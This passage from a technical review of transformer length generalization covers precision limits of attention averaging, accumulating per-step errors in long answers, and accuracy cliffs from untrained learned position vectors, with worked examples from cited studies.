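Researchers cannot meet the conditions of these theorems in practice. The required lengths are too great, and the networks must agree on every string up to the bound, when there are about 10^15 two-symbol strings of length 50 alone. A flat curve from length 50 to 500 is good evidence of the network's accuracy on strings of the tested kind at the tested lengths. Any broader claim needs other support, such as an inspection of the network's internals.

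### When a program exists but training misses it

A C-RASP program shows that a solution is available, but training can still fail to find it, and one reason is that the training strings are too short to be informative. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* includes a task of deciding whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet have appeared. About three in a million random strings of length 15 contain all 15 symbols, compared with about 92% at length 75. In experiments on this and two other families of tasks, lengthening the training strings often helped far more than adding the same number of tokens as extra short strings. A failure after training on short strings may therefore be due more to the data than to the architecture.

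The length of the program also matters. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of parity that accepts only strings with an even number of a's up to some cap. A program can solve this task by listing the allowed counts, which takes 51 entries for a cap of 100. Checking for more than 100 a's takes a single comparison. Transformers generalize almost perfectly on this second task but fail on capped parity even at moderate caps.

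Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in program length for programs that either do not nest their counts or only compare sums of counts with fixed thresholds. This upper bound is exponential in the cap for capped parity and polynomial in the threshold for the single comparison. The bound fits the failures on capped parity, although it does not prove that the task needs that many strings. A forecast should therefore depend on whether a short program exists for the task, because a model may not be able to learn a long list of special cases.

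Even when a three-line program can solve a task, a trained transformer may not stay accurate on longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained 20 one-layer networks without position encoding on majority, using odd lengths up to 51. At length 511, about ten times the longest training length, their mean accuracy was 82.6% (95% confidence interval 77.6% to 87.5%), compared with 50% for guessing.

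A very small error can produce a score like this. Suppose a network accepts a string when more than 50.9% of its symbols are 1s. This rule is right on every string of odd length up to 51, because 26 ones out of 51 is 50.98%. The training strings therefore do not distinguish it from true majority. At length 511, it wrongly rejects strings with 256 to 260 ones. About 17% of random strings fall in that range, so the network would score about 83%. This is only one possible explanation, since a few badly wrong networks could produce the same mean.

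Zhu and Chiang also measured how precise a solution has to be by calculating what share of all weight settings, within fixed limits, gives the right answer on every string of length n. For majority, this share shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n), because the boundary must fall between two proportions of 1s that differ by 1/n. By this formula, the share is about 16 times smaller at length 511 than at 51.

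They compared this with two tasks in which the network has access to positions. In one, the network returns the first symbol. The share of exact solutions does not shrink towards zero, and all the trained networks scored 100% at length 511. In the other, the network returns the symbol at a position k given in the input. The share shrinks as 1/n³, or about 1,000-fold over the same range, and mean accuracy at length 511 was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

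The calculation also suggested why the lookup task is hard. Attention must peak at position k for every k, and small errors in the weights tilt the scores around that peak by an amount that grows with k². Zhu and Chiang changed the attention formula so that the tilt grows only with k, and accuracy at length 511 rose to 85.1%.

However, the share of exact solutions does not always predict accuracy. Adding a fixed sine-and-cosine position encoding makes the share for majority shrink much faster, as 1/(n³ log n), yet networks with this encoding did about as well as those without it. The calculation treats all weight settings within the limits as equally likely, while training starts in one region and moves towards others. It also covers only networks with one layer and one attention head, so deeper networks may behave differently.

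## Reading a gradual decline

When accuracy falls smoothly over a wide span of lengths, the network is probably computing an approximation that gets slightly worse with each added token. It may be averaging over its input, so that the values it must tell apart move closer together as the input grows. Or it may make small errors at every step of a long answer, which add up. These two mechanisms can produce similar curves, but they fail on different strings.

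### Averages that crowd together

An attention head that averages over n symbols returns k/n, where k is the number of 1s, so its outputs for consecutive counts differ by 1/n. This gap shrinks from 0.02 at 50 tokens to 0.002 at 500, so the later layers must distinguish values ten times closer together with the same weights.

Number formats set an outer limit on this. Bfloat16, common in large language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits, and float16 keeps 11. From 0.5 up to 1, bfloat16 values are therefore 1/256 apart and float16 values are 1/2,048 apart. Beyond about 256 tokens in bfloat16, or 2,048 in float16, some neighbouring counts round to the same number, and no later layer can separate them.

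The limit also depends on how the network codes the count. In the majority task, the two hardest counts give fractions just below and just above one half. Bfloat16 values are twice as close together between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1, so for odd lengths the two fractions don't both round to exactly 0.5 until 513 tokens. If a network codes each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, the hardest cases average close to zero, where the spacing is much finer, and bfloat16 can store a surplus of one symbol in 10,000. But a transformer adds each layer's output to the vector already at that position. If that vector holds a number between 1 and 2 in the same coordinate, the spacing there is 1/128, and the small surplus is lost to rounding.

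A decline that starts at 100 tokens is therefore unlikely to come from rounding k/n in either format. The weights can cause a decline at much shorter lengths than rounding does, for example through a slightly misplaced threshold. Running the same weights in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits, distinguishes the two causes, because the decline moves to longer inputs only if rounding caused it.

### Near-ties fail first

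Suppose a network decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s from k/n, the fraction of 1s, but guesses whenever k/n is less than 0.01 from one half. On random strings of 0s and 1s, its accuracy is about 0.96 at 100 tokens, 0.86 at 400, 0.66 at 2,500 and 0.52 at 10,000.

The network's rule is the same at every length. What changes is how close random strings come to a tie. The number of 1s in a random string typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, so k/n typically differs from one half by 1/(2√n). That is 0.05 at 100 tokens, well outside the guessing zone, and 0.005 at 10,000, well inside it. If the zone extends a distance δ on either side of one half and Z is a standard normal variable,

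accuracy ≈ 1 − ½ × P(|Z| < 2δ√n)

Halving δ therefore stretches the whole curve to four times the length.

Errors occur on strings with nearly equal numbers of 1s and 0s. At 100 tokens, only exact ties fall inside the zone. A string with 60% 1s is classified correctly at any length. If a string has 20 more 1s than 0s, its fraction of 1s is 10/n above one half, so it is classified correctly up to 1,000 tokens, and beyond that the output is a guess. The zone will be blurrier in real networks, but errors should still concentrate near ties.

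Depending on the test strings, the same precision-limited network's accuracy can decline gradually, stay flat or drop suddenly as length increases. If every number of 1s from 0 to n is equally likely, as in the parity tests of Huang and colleagues, about 2% of long strings fall in the guessing zone, and accuracy stays at about 99% however long the strings get. If the researcher tests only the closest possible votes at odd lengths, accuracy is perfect up to 49 tokens and falls to chance at 51.

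Measuring accuracy separately for each class can distinguish mechanisms that give similar overall accuracy. A threshold misplaced at 50.9% could explain the score of Zhu and Chiang's majority networks at 511 tokens, but a guessing zone of 0.01 would give almost the same accuracy, 83%. The misplaced threshold would wrongly reject about 34% of the strings with a majority of 1s and make no other errors, while the guessing zone would misclassify about 17% of the strings in each class.

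### A network that computes frequencies

Delétang and colleagues looked inside a transformer whose accuracy declined in this way. The network reads a list of moves around a circle of five places (stay, one step forward, one step back) and outputs the final place. Their best network scored 61.9%, while guessing would score 20%.

The network had five layers with eight attention heads each. In the first layer, some heads picked out particular moves, and others spread their attention evenly over the whole string. Even attention gives the share of each move, not how many there are. The researchers took 512 strings at each of several lengths and plotted the network's internal vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. At length 20, the vectors in the last layer formed five separate clusters. On longer strings, the plots showed the 1/n crowding, as the clusters drifted towards the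 centre and mixed.

Crowding reduces accuracy more here than in majority. The answer depends on the number of forward steps minus the number of backward steps, up to multiples of five. Changing that difference by one always changes the answer, so every string is a near-tie. Suppose the network estimates the difference divided by n, with random noise of standard deviation 0.002, and picks the nearest possible value. Its accuracy is about 99% at 100 moves, 68% at 250, 38% at 500 and 22% at 1,000, which is almost chance. Sorting strings by margin would reveal nothing, since they all have the same margin.

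The inspection is good evidence for this one network, with some limits. A plot of two directions can miss separation along others, and the researchers did not alter the vectors to check whether the answer depended on them. The network was also the best of many, whose mean score was only 33.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. In a separate experiment, transformers with relative position encodings scored between 22% and 26% on this task, with 5 to 25 layers and up to ten million training steps. The same mechanism should also give partial success on parity, but the best score there was 52%, so training evidently does not always produce it.

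### What it costs to keep counts apart

A network can compensate for crowding by magnifying small differences, which takes larger weights. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the weights must be. Their model is a single attention head with no position encoding or feed-forward network. It reads a string of spaces and letters, followed by an end marker, and outputs the number of spaces. The theory assumes exact arithmetic, with no rounding inside the network.

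The end marker is essential. In a string made only of spaces, the share of spaces is 1 at every length and carries no information about the count. If the marker receives g times as much attention as a space, the spaces' share becomes n/(n+g) for n spaces, which does rise with n, though by smaller and smaller steps. A read-out that multiplies this share by a constant cannot make the steps equal. It can come close if g is so large that every count falls on the nearly straight beginning of the curve. In one of their constructions, the output for n spaces and m letters is

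output = g·n / (n + m + g)

and the answer is correct if this rounds to n. To count correctly in all strings of up to L symbols, g must grow in proportion to L², and 2L² is enough.

Their formula also shows what happens past the trained range. With L = 100 and g = 20,000, the output on 100 spaces is 99.5, just close enough to round to 100, but on 200 spaces it is 198. In strings of 200 symbols, the network counts correctly up to 50 spaces, and in strings of 400 symbols only up to 25. If every count is equally likely, accuracy falls from 100% at 100 symbols to 45% at 150, 25% at 200 and 6% at 400. The decline begins right after the trained range. Every wrong answer is too low, a clue that would be lost if answers were scored only as right or wrong.

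The required weights also depend on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length and sometimes then multiplies its entries by learned factors. Shaffy and colleagues capped the length of each trained vector separately and asked how fast the cap must rise with L.

| Model with one attention head | Growth of the required cap | Factor for doubling L |
|---|---|---|
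| No normalization | L | 2 |
| Normalization after attention, no learned scale | L^(3/2) | 2.8 |
| Normalization after attention, learned scale | L^(3/4) | 1.7 |
| Normalization before attention, learned scale | L | 2 |
| Normalization before attention, no learned scale | impossible beyond a fixed length | – |
| Attention without softmax or later normalization | none | 1 |

Normalization after attention can help even though it discards a vector's length, because the vector's direction still encodes the count. Softmax divides by a quantity that grows in proportion to 1 + x, where x is the contribution of the spaces relative to that of the marker, while normalization divides by √(1 + x²). When x is 0.1, the softmax divisor grows by 10% and the normalization divisor by only 0.5%, so normalization keeps the counts evenly spaced for longer. The learned scale helps by adding to the magnification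 that the read-out vector would otherwise have to provide alone. Normalization before attention limits how strongly the head can favour the marker, so g cannot grow as needed and no read-out can restore even spacing.

These rates are for a regression read-out, which outputs one number and rounds it. A classification read-out gives each possible count a score and picks the highest. It needs only the order of the counts, not equal spacing, so its weights can stay bounded. However, the network has to store a separate output vector for every count, and the winning score's lead shrinks as the input gets longer. In trained networks, the smallest lead fell from about 10^−3 at L = 100 to 10^−6 at L = 1,000, which is so small that a low-precision format would lose it.

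Training reproduced part of the theory. With capped weights, the longest range that networks could count grew as the cap to the power 1.00 without normalization and 0.68 with normalization after attention; the predicted powers were 1 and 2/3. With a learned scale, the power was 1.00 instead of the predicted 4/3, and at large caps the optimizer failed to find solutions that must exist according to the theory. Ordinary gradient training was even slower. After 20 million updates, six networks trained to count up to 250 averaged about 99% accuracy on unseen strings, but only one was right on every string. The weights had become large enough by then, but g had not.

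Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this explains some failures on longer inputs. Training enlarges the weights only until the network can count to L. A sufficiently longer input needs larger weights, so no weights of the size reached in training would count correctly, whatever the training data. They call this a hypothesis for larger models because the proofs cover only one head in one layer.

Two earlier results that they cite are consistent with this. Ouellette and colleagues (2023) found that a small network without softmax or layer normalization counted correctly on larger inputs than it had trained on. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that decides parity correctly at every length, but its output probabilities approach one half as strings grow. Adding layer normalization kept the probabilities away from one half. In exact arithmetic, both versions would have 100% accuracy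 at every length, and only the saved probabilities would show that the version without layer normalization was approaching its limit.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Shaffy and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B lists of 256 items and asked how many were of a certain kind. In the last layer, neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. A linear read-out fitted to an early layer was right on 77% of the low counts and 62% of the high ones. However, every list had the same length, and plain averaging spaces counts evenly when the length is fixed, so it cannot by itself explain the crowding in Qwen3-4B.

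### Errors that accumulate over a long answer

In the simplest model, an answer is correct only if all c steps succeed, and each step fails independently with probability p. Accuracy is then (1 − p)^c, the same form as whole-string accuracy under independent errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the bound e^(−pc), which is very close to this accuracy when p is small. The curve has a half-life, meaning that accuracy halves after a fixed number of additional steps, whatever its current level. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents, measuring task length by how long a person needs. If the failure rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

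In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of argument to explain why language models of the time failed at long multiplication, logic puzzles and a list-optimisation problem. They also allowed for a wrong path returning to the right one by luck. If this happens with probability at most r at each step, and a correct path goes wrong with probability p, accuracy decays exponentially towards a level of at most r/(r + p), which is about 9% when p is 1% and r is 0.1%.

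Data from Dziri and colleagues show how loosely such a model can fit. When the transformer correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its written working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. It often reached the right product without following the steps it wrote down, so the number of written steps was the wrong value for c. The researchers took these correct answers with faulty working as a sign of memorised products.

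In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors add up over the input, rather than each step failing separately. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that solves the task perfectly. The real model's attention weights are slightly different, so it gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens, which causes these errors. While the total error is small, the correct token is still the closest to the model's output, and choosing it removes the error. Once the total exceeds a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

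To turn this into a formula, they consider the largest error during an answer and assume that it can point in q independent directions. In each direction its size is normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to c^α, where c is the length of the task. The answer is correct if the total stays below the threshold. This gives

accuracy = P( X < q / (r·c^(2α)) )

where X is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables and r measures the noise relative to the threshold. (Raju and Netrapalli write the same quantity with the incomplete gamma function, which also allows fractional q.) If the small errors from different tokens are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is ½. If they all push the same way, as they might when the same faulty weights process the same few symbols again and again, α is 1. They set α to 1, which leaves two parameters, q and r.

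For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)). The table compares its values at r = 0.0001 with those for independent errors at 0.46% per step, a rate chosen so that the two agree at 100 steps.

| Length c | Independent errors | Accumulating error, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

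The accumulating error produces a plateau, then a faster fall, then a long tail. In the tail, the limit on X is very small, and the probability of staying below it is proportional to the volume of a q-dimensional ball whose radius is the square root of the limit. That radius is proportional to c^(−α), so the volume and the accuracy are proportional to c^(−αq). The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, but its appendix derives an expansion with −αq, which matches the numerical results. For q = 2 and α = 1, going from 400 to 800 steps cuts accuracy from 0.061 to 0.016, a factor of about 4, whereas the exponent in the main text would require a factor of 16.

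In practice, accuracy on long inputs does little to distinguish the two models. At 2,000 steps, accuracy is 0.0001 with independent errors and 0.0025 with accumulating error, so 200 prompts would probably yield no correct answers under either model. Short inputs distinguish them much better. At 20 steps, 200 prompts would yield about 18 wrong answers with independent errors and none with accumulating error.

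Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 per length. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it
- choosing non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum
- writing the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed procedure
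- binary addition
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

The formula fitted well in almost every case. It overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists, where the plateau should have been flat. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy was erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods at different lengths. When they made the model follow a fixed procedure and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt, the formula fitted.

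The study's Tower of Hanoi result is meant as an answer to Shojaee and colleagues, who had described the fall in accuracy as a collapse of reasoning. The study's prompt gave a rule for finding each move and shuffled the disks' labels to prevent recall of a memorised solution. The model only had to carry out the rule, but accuracy still fell. According to the fitted parameters, it drops to 50% at about 40 moves for DeepSeek R1, 70 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Accuracy can therefore fall this way even when the model does not have to find a method. The study did not examine attention inside any of the three models, so the result does not show that accumulated attention error is the cause.

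They also tried to reduce the error by asking Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, and then multiply the polynomials. By the fitted parameters, the length at which Flash multiplied correctly half the time rose from about 8 digits to 17. Flash also performed better with this prompt than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Better-focused attention would produce this improvement, but the new prompt also changed the procedure and made the model write out more steps.

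### How much a fitted curve can decide

A good fit from two adjustable parameters is weak evidence for the mechanism they are meant to describe. Raju and Netrapalli found that α = ½ and α = 1 fitted equally well on average, with the best value in between at 0.74. They chose 1 because they could then interpret q as the number of plausible wrong tokens. But q ranged from 0.56 to 13.9 among the well-fitting curves, and 0.56 is hard to interpret as a number of tokens. The data therefore do not settle whether the small errors add up in the same direction or partly cancel, which is the main physical claim in the choice of α.

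Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, compared several formulas. They gave five language models three tasks of adjustable length: shifting every letter in a string to the next in the alphabet, adding integers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators symbol by symbol. The independent-error formula fit clearly worse than the others on all 19 curves, because accuracy stayed high for longer and then fell faster than it predicts. The four other formulas, each with two parameters, fit the data about equally well, although one of them, the stretched exponential, fit slightly better than the rest on 14 curves.

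The four formulas gave similar lengths for 50% accuracy, typically agreeing to within 6% and always to within 15%. A researcher can report that length with confidence, but not the formula. Hou and colleagues posed ten problems in each prompt, so a test at length N required about 10N symbols of output, and the lengths may not apply to prompts with a single problem.

They conclude that errors at different steps influence each other. The curves support only the narrower conclusion that the error rate per step rises with the length of the task. Clustering alone would instead raise whole-string accuracy, because more answers are free of errors when the average error rate stays the same but the errors fall in fewer answers. A rising error rate could come from one error causing others, from noise that accumulates as Raju and Netrapalli propose, or from attention that spreads over more tokens in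 longer inputs.

Splitting the task tests for a rising error rate more directly than fitting a curve does. If each step fails independently at a constant rate p, splitting a task of N steps in half doesn't change the overall accuracy, because (1 − p)^(N/2) squared is (1 − p)^N. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply operator strings in pieces and then join the results. The length at which it was right half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three, which rules out a constant rate for that model and task. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less under the same scoring, because it often made mistakes when joining pieces that were each correct.

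Accuracy can fall more slowly than an exponential because some test strings are harder than others, even if the network does not improve as it goes along. Suppose half the strings have an error rate of 0.1% per token and the other half 2%. Whole-string accuracy is then 66% at 50 tokens and 34% at 400. Most of the hard strings fail early, so nearly all the strings still correct at 400 tokens are easy ones. Someone who assumed a single error rate would calculate 0.8% per token at 50 tokens and 0.3% at 400, and wrongly conclude that the network improves over the course of a string.

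Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this for curves of agents' success against task length. Some analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, had replaced the constant failure rate with one that declines during a task. Zhao shows that the same curves can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, or from tasks whose failure rates rise.

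Running each task twice can help show whether the failure rate rises within tasks. If the rate is a constant λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), the same as one run of length 2t. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over easy and hard tasks. If two runs of length t both succeed more often than one run of length 2t, the failure rate rises within tasks, provided that longer tasks are not harder in some other way. Zhao found signs of this for five leading models in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, but in a later release of the data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The comparison also requires independent runs. A small transformer produces the same output for the same string every time, so its runs would agree perfectly, which would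 look like a sharply rising failure rate.

The remaining comparison is between crowded averages and accumulated errors, both of which involve small errors that eventually cross a threshold. On random strings, the shape of the curve helps somewhat to distinguish them. The accuracy of the majority network that guesses near ties, measured above chance, falls from 0.73 at 400 tokens to 0.05 at 10,000, while an exponential starting from the same point would fall to 0.0003. The language models' curves fell faster than an exponential. But the majority network's slow decline depends on the random strings as much as on the network, and a different test set would remove it.

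Holding the margin fixed and changing the length is more useful. If a majority network loses precision only because it averages, a string with 51% 1s should be about as hard at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000, since k/n is the same. If noise builds up with every token, the longer string should be harder.

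## Reading a cliff at the longest trained length

If accuracy falls to chance within a few tokens of the longest training length, the network may have learned its rule separately for each trained position. Learned absolute position encodings make this drop almost certain on some tasks. Networks with other encodings, or with none, can fail just as abruptly for different reasons, so a steep drop at this length suggests position-specific learning but does not confirm it.

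### How a rule becomes tied to trained positions

Suppose a one-layer network has to name the token just before the last one, and trains on strings of 8 to 16 random symbols. Counting positions from 0, the last token is at position 7 in the shortest strings and at position 15 in the longest. With a learned absolute encoding, the network adds a position vector p to each symbol vector x. The score that the last position n gives to an earlier position t is then

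score = (x_n + p_n) · W(x_t + p_t)

where W is a matrix of trained weights. Because the symbols are random, only the position vectors can reveal where the target is. The network needs a high score for nine pairs of positions: 7 and 6, 8 and 7, and so on up to 15 and 14. Nine separate entries are enough, and nothing in the training strings forces the network to learn the general rule "one position back".

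In a string of 20 tokens, the last token is at position 19 and the target is at 18. Gradient descent changes each number in the network according to how a small change in it would affect the error. No training string used the vectors for positions 18 and 19, so changing them would not have affected the error, and their gradient was zero throughout training. As Singh and colleagues note in their proof, these vectors are therefore statistically independent of the task. Position 18 is no more likely to get a high score than 16 or 17, and a trained position may well outscore all three.

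Han and colleagues calculate that if attention peaks at one of m untrained positions before the last token, it peaks at the right one with probability 1/m. In their simulations, weights able to handle the longer strings existed for about 20% to 35% of random draws of the untrained vectors. Training can find these weights only by luck, because the error on short strings does not depend on the untrained vectors.

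### One task with two encodings

Singh and colleagues trained one-layer networks with a single attention head on this task, using 20 symbols, so guessing would score 0.05. Averaged over eight runs, networks with a learned absolute encoding scored 1.00 on trained lengths and about 0.07 on longer strings. The shortest of those longer strings had 20 tokens, so the whole drop happened within four tokens of the longest training length. Networks with rotary encoding declined gradually, from 1.00 at 12 tokens to 0.83 at 48.

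A network that spread its attention evenly over 48 tokens and named the most common symbol would score about 0.12, so the score of 0.07 does not mean that the network sometimes found the target.

The attention patterns explain the difference. In the rotary networks, attention peaked at the correct distance in every run at every tested length. When Singh and colleagues plotted attention against distance from the last token, the profiles for different lengths coincided. With the learned encoding, the profiles lined up only when plotted against absolute position. The head kept attending to the same place inside the trained range while the target moved away.

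Weight decay changed where attention peaked. In a version with the target two tokens back, the peak was around position 7 without weight decay and close to position 13 with strong weight decay. Position 13 is where the target is in a 16-token string, the longest in training. Accuracy on longer strings stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 in both cases.

Singh and colleagues also tried three repairs on the trained networks without retraining them, and accuracy stayed at 0.05 or 0.06. Two of the repairs, interpolating the table of position vectors and rescaling the position numbers, fit a longer string into the trained range. In a string of 48 tokens, this puts neighbouring tokens only a third of a trained step apart, so a head that learned to attend two positions back attends about six tokens back. The third repair gives every token past the last trained position that position's vector, which makes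 those tokens impossible to tell apart by position. A position-bound lookup should fail under all three repairs, so these failures do not suggest that the cliff has a different cause.

The rotary networks' decline has a different cause. Their scores depend on distance alone, so the target keeps the same score in a longer string, but every added token takes a little of the attention. If r is the average weight of another token relative to the target's, then in a string of L tokens

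weight on the target = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)·r)

When the target is one token back, a fitted version of this formula puts about 87% of the attention on it at 16 tokens and 54% at 48. Accuracy falls more slowly than this weight because the rest of the attention is divided among many symbols, so the target usually still receives more than any other symbol.

The speed of the decline depends on the width of the head. With the target two tokens back, a head of width 64 still scored 1.00 at 48 tokens, while a head of width 16 fell to 0.64 at 32 tokens and 0.41 at 48. Someone who tested the narrow head only at 16 and 48 tokens could easily mistake its decline for a cliff.

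### The same cliff in per-token accuracy

To test a more realistic design, Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to output, at every position, the token three places back. The longest training length was again 16 tokens. Rotary encoding kept per-token accuracy at 1.00 up to 48 tokens. With the learned encoding, accuracy was 0.66 at 24 tokens, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48, which looks like a slope.

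As with the network that copies 50 bits and guesses the rest, the slope comes from averaging. The 16 trained positions make up 67%, 50% and 33% of those lengths. Plotting accuracy against output position instead of string length would show a single drop at the end of the trained range.

Only the second half of that plot is evidence about the mechanism. In a network with a left-to-right mask, later tokens cannot affect earlier outputs, so the first 16 outputs of a 48-token string are the same as if the string had ended there. They stay correct whatever the network has learned, as long as the encoding does not change with the length of the string. Accuracy then drops to chance at the next positions instead of declining over many of them, and this is the evidence for a position-bound lookup.

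### Which tasks should show a cliff

A network with a learned absolute encoding does not necessarily fail on every task. Han and colleagues devised a way to predict which combinations of encoding and task will generalize before training a transformer. They first write down which earlier position each position must attend to. They then fit the scores of one attention head, using position alone, so that it attends correctly in strings of up to 20 tokens. Finally, they apply the same scores to a longer string and record the share of new positions where the correct target gets the highest score.

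They compared this share with the accuracy of trained networks for five encodings and seven tasks, at lengths of 30 to 80. Among networks with one layer and one head, six of the 35 combinations kept at least 50% accuracy. All six had a predicted share of 1.00, and none of the other 29 had a share above 0.36. Four of the six used rotary encoding, on the tasks where the target is always the same distance back. The other two used learned absolute and sine-and-cosine encodings, on the task of returning the first token.

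Networks with the learned encoding scored 1.00 on returning the first token and 0.08 on returning the previous one, which is chance with 12 symbols. They also scored 1.00 on returning the token at position 2 or position 5, in strings of up to 80 tokens. Rotary networks could not learn those last two tasks even on short strings. The cliff therefore depends on both the encoding and whether the task needs a fixed position or a fixed distance.

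Han and colleagues gave every position from 20 onwards the vector of position 19. The last token of a long string therefore still attends to the first token, because its vector was trained to do so. If the new positions had random vectors instead, the curve would not be guaranteed to stay flat. In a simulation of that case, attention reached the first token at most about five times as often as a random pick among the untrained positions would reach any given one. Researchers should therefore check what their code does with positions beyond the trained range before interpreting a flat curve or a cliff.

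The prediction works mainly as a yes-or-no test, and it was no better than a simple rule that pairs relative encodings with fixed distances and absolute encodings with fixed positions. Han and colleagues present the prediction as an explanation of that rule. It covers only a single head that ignores the symbols. In networks with two layers and four heads, ALiBi's score rose from below 0.20 to 1.00 on both returning the previous token and returning the first token, although the predicted share for both was zero. Networks with no encoding improved by the same amount on the first token. The learned encoding stayed at 0.08 on the previous token, so the extra layer and heads did not make up for the missing position information.

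### Training on later positions

If untrained vectors cause the cliff, training them should remove it, even if the training strings stay short. One method is to start each string at a random position, as Huang and colleagues did in their tests of C-RASP. A string of 50 tokens may then occupy positions 0 to 49 in one batch and 90 to 139 in the next, so every vector in the table gets trained. But two tokens in a string are still never more than 49 positions apart. The network has not been trained to attend from position 140 to position 5, for example, so a task that requires attention over long distances could still fail just past the trained length.

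Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, used random positions instead. For each batch, they drew a different number between 1 and 2,048 for each token in a string, sorted the numbers, and used them as the positions. A string of five tokens might get positions 12, 340, 671, 1,502 and 1,980. This trains the whole table and also covers long distances. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, drawing the test positions in the same way. In a test with sine-and-cosine encodings, accuracy without sorting was near chance on almost every task.

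The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all test lengths, for the best of 30 runs.

| Task | Learned encoding | Learned, scattered positions | Relative, scattered positions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | 50.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Sorting | 25.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 20 |
| Binary addition | 49.8 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 50 |
| Reversing a string | 50.7 | 52.9 | 95.1 | 50 |
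| Writing a string twice | 50.8 | 53.0 | 75.1 | 50 |
| Parity | 50.3 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 50 |

On the first two tasks, training the missing vectors removed nearly all of the failure. Ruoss and colleagues also attribute the near-chance scores of the ordinary learned encoding to these vectors. But with a learned encoding, accuracy on reversing a string stayed close to chance even after the whole table had been trained. The relative encoding reached 95.1% on the same task, so not all transformers fail at it. Parity failed with every encoding, as one would expect for a task with no C-RASP program.

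Untrained position vectors may also disrupt a computation that does not use position. In the circle task, where the order of the moves does not matter, the best score was 61.9% with no encoding, 49.7% with scattered learned positions, and 24.2% with a learned encoding. But most other ordinary encodings lowered the score about as much as the learned one, so untrained vectors cannot be the only cause of the drop.

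A cliff that remains after either method needs another explanation. With random starting positions, untrained distances could still be the cause. Scattered positions train both the table and the long distances, so the cause is more likely to be that the task has no general solution or that attention spreads too thinly over long strings. Ruoss and colleagues name less sharply peaked attention as a further cause of failure.

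Scattered positions also introduce a smaller mismatch. Neighbouring tokens are about 50 positions apart on average when 40 tokens are spread over 2,048 positions, but only about 4 apart when there are 500 tokens, much closer than in most training strings. Because this spacing shrinks steadily with length, it should cause a gradual decline in accuracy rather than a cliff at 41 symbols. The averages in the table can't show whether the drop was gradual or sudden.

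### A position-tied rule that fails gently

A rule can depend on position and still mostly work beyond the trained range. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer on strings with three types of bracket. At every token, the model had to output the current nesting depth, among other things. One head computes the same average as the averaging network for Dyck-1. The feed-forward network then has to multiply that average by the number of tokens so far to recover the whole-number depth. It does this approximately, using thresholds that depend on position.

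A network trained on lengths of 2 to 62 reported depth correctly 99.99% of the time on strings of 50 to 60 tokens. When training stopped at length 48, accuracy on those strings fell to about 95%. McCann attributes the drop to the thresholds, which fit the trained positions and are slightly off at new ones.

The encoding explains why there was no collapse. McCann used fixed formulas instead of a learned table. One of them is 1 divided by the number of tokens so far, which falls only from 0.021 at the 48th token to 0.017 at the 60th, so the network's inputs at the new positions were close to ones from training. In a learned table, the vector for the 49th token has no relation to the vector for the 48th.

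However, the 95% may hide a sharper drop. A string of 50 to 60 tokens has on average seven tokens beyond the 48th, about 13% of the total. If the figure is an average over all tokens and every error fell on those seven, accuracy on them was about 60%. The network could not read more than 64 tokens, so the experiment could not test whether accuracy would keep falling at greater lengths. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a position-tied rule must fail completely at the first new length, but it is weak evidence that such rules usually lose accuracy gradually.

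### Cliffs without untrained position vectors

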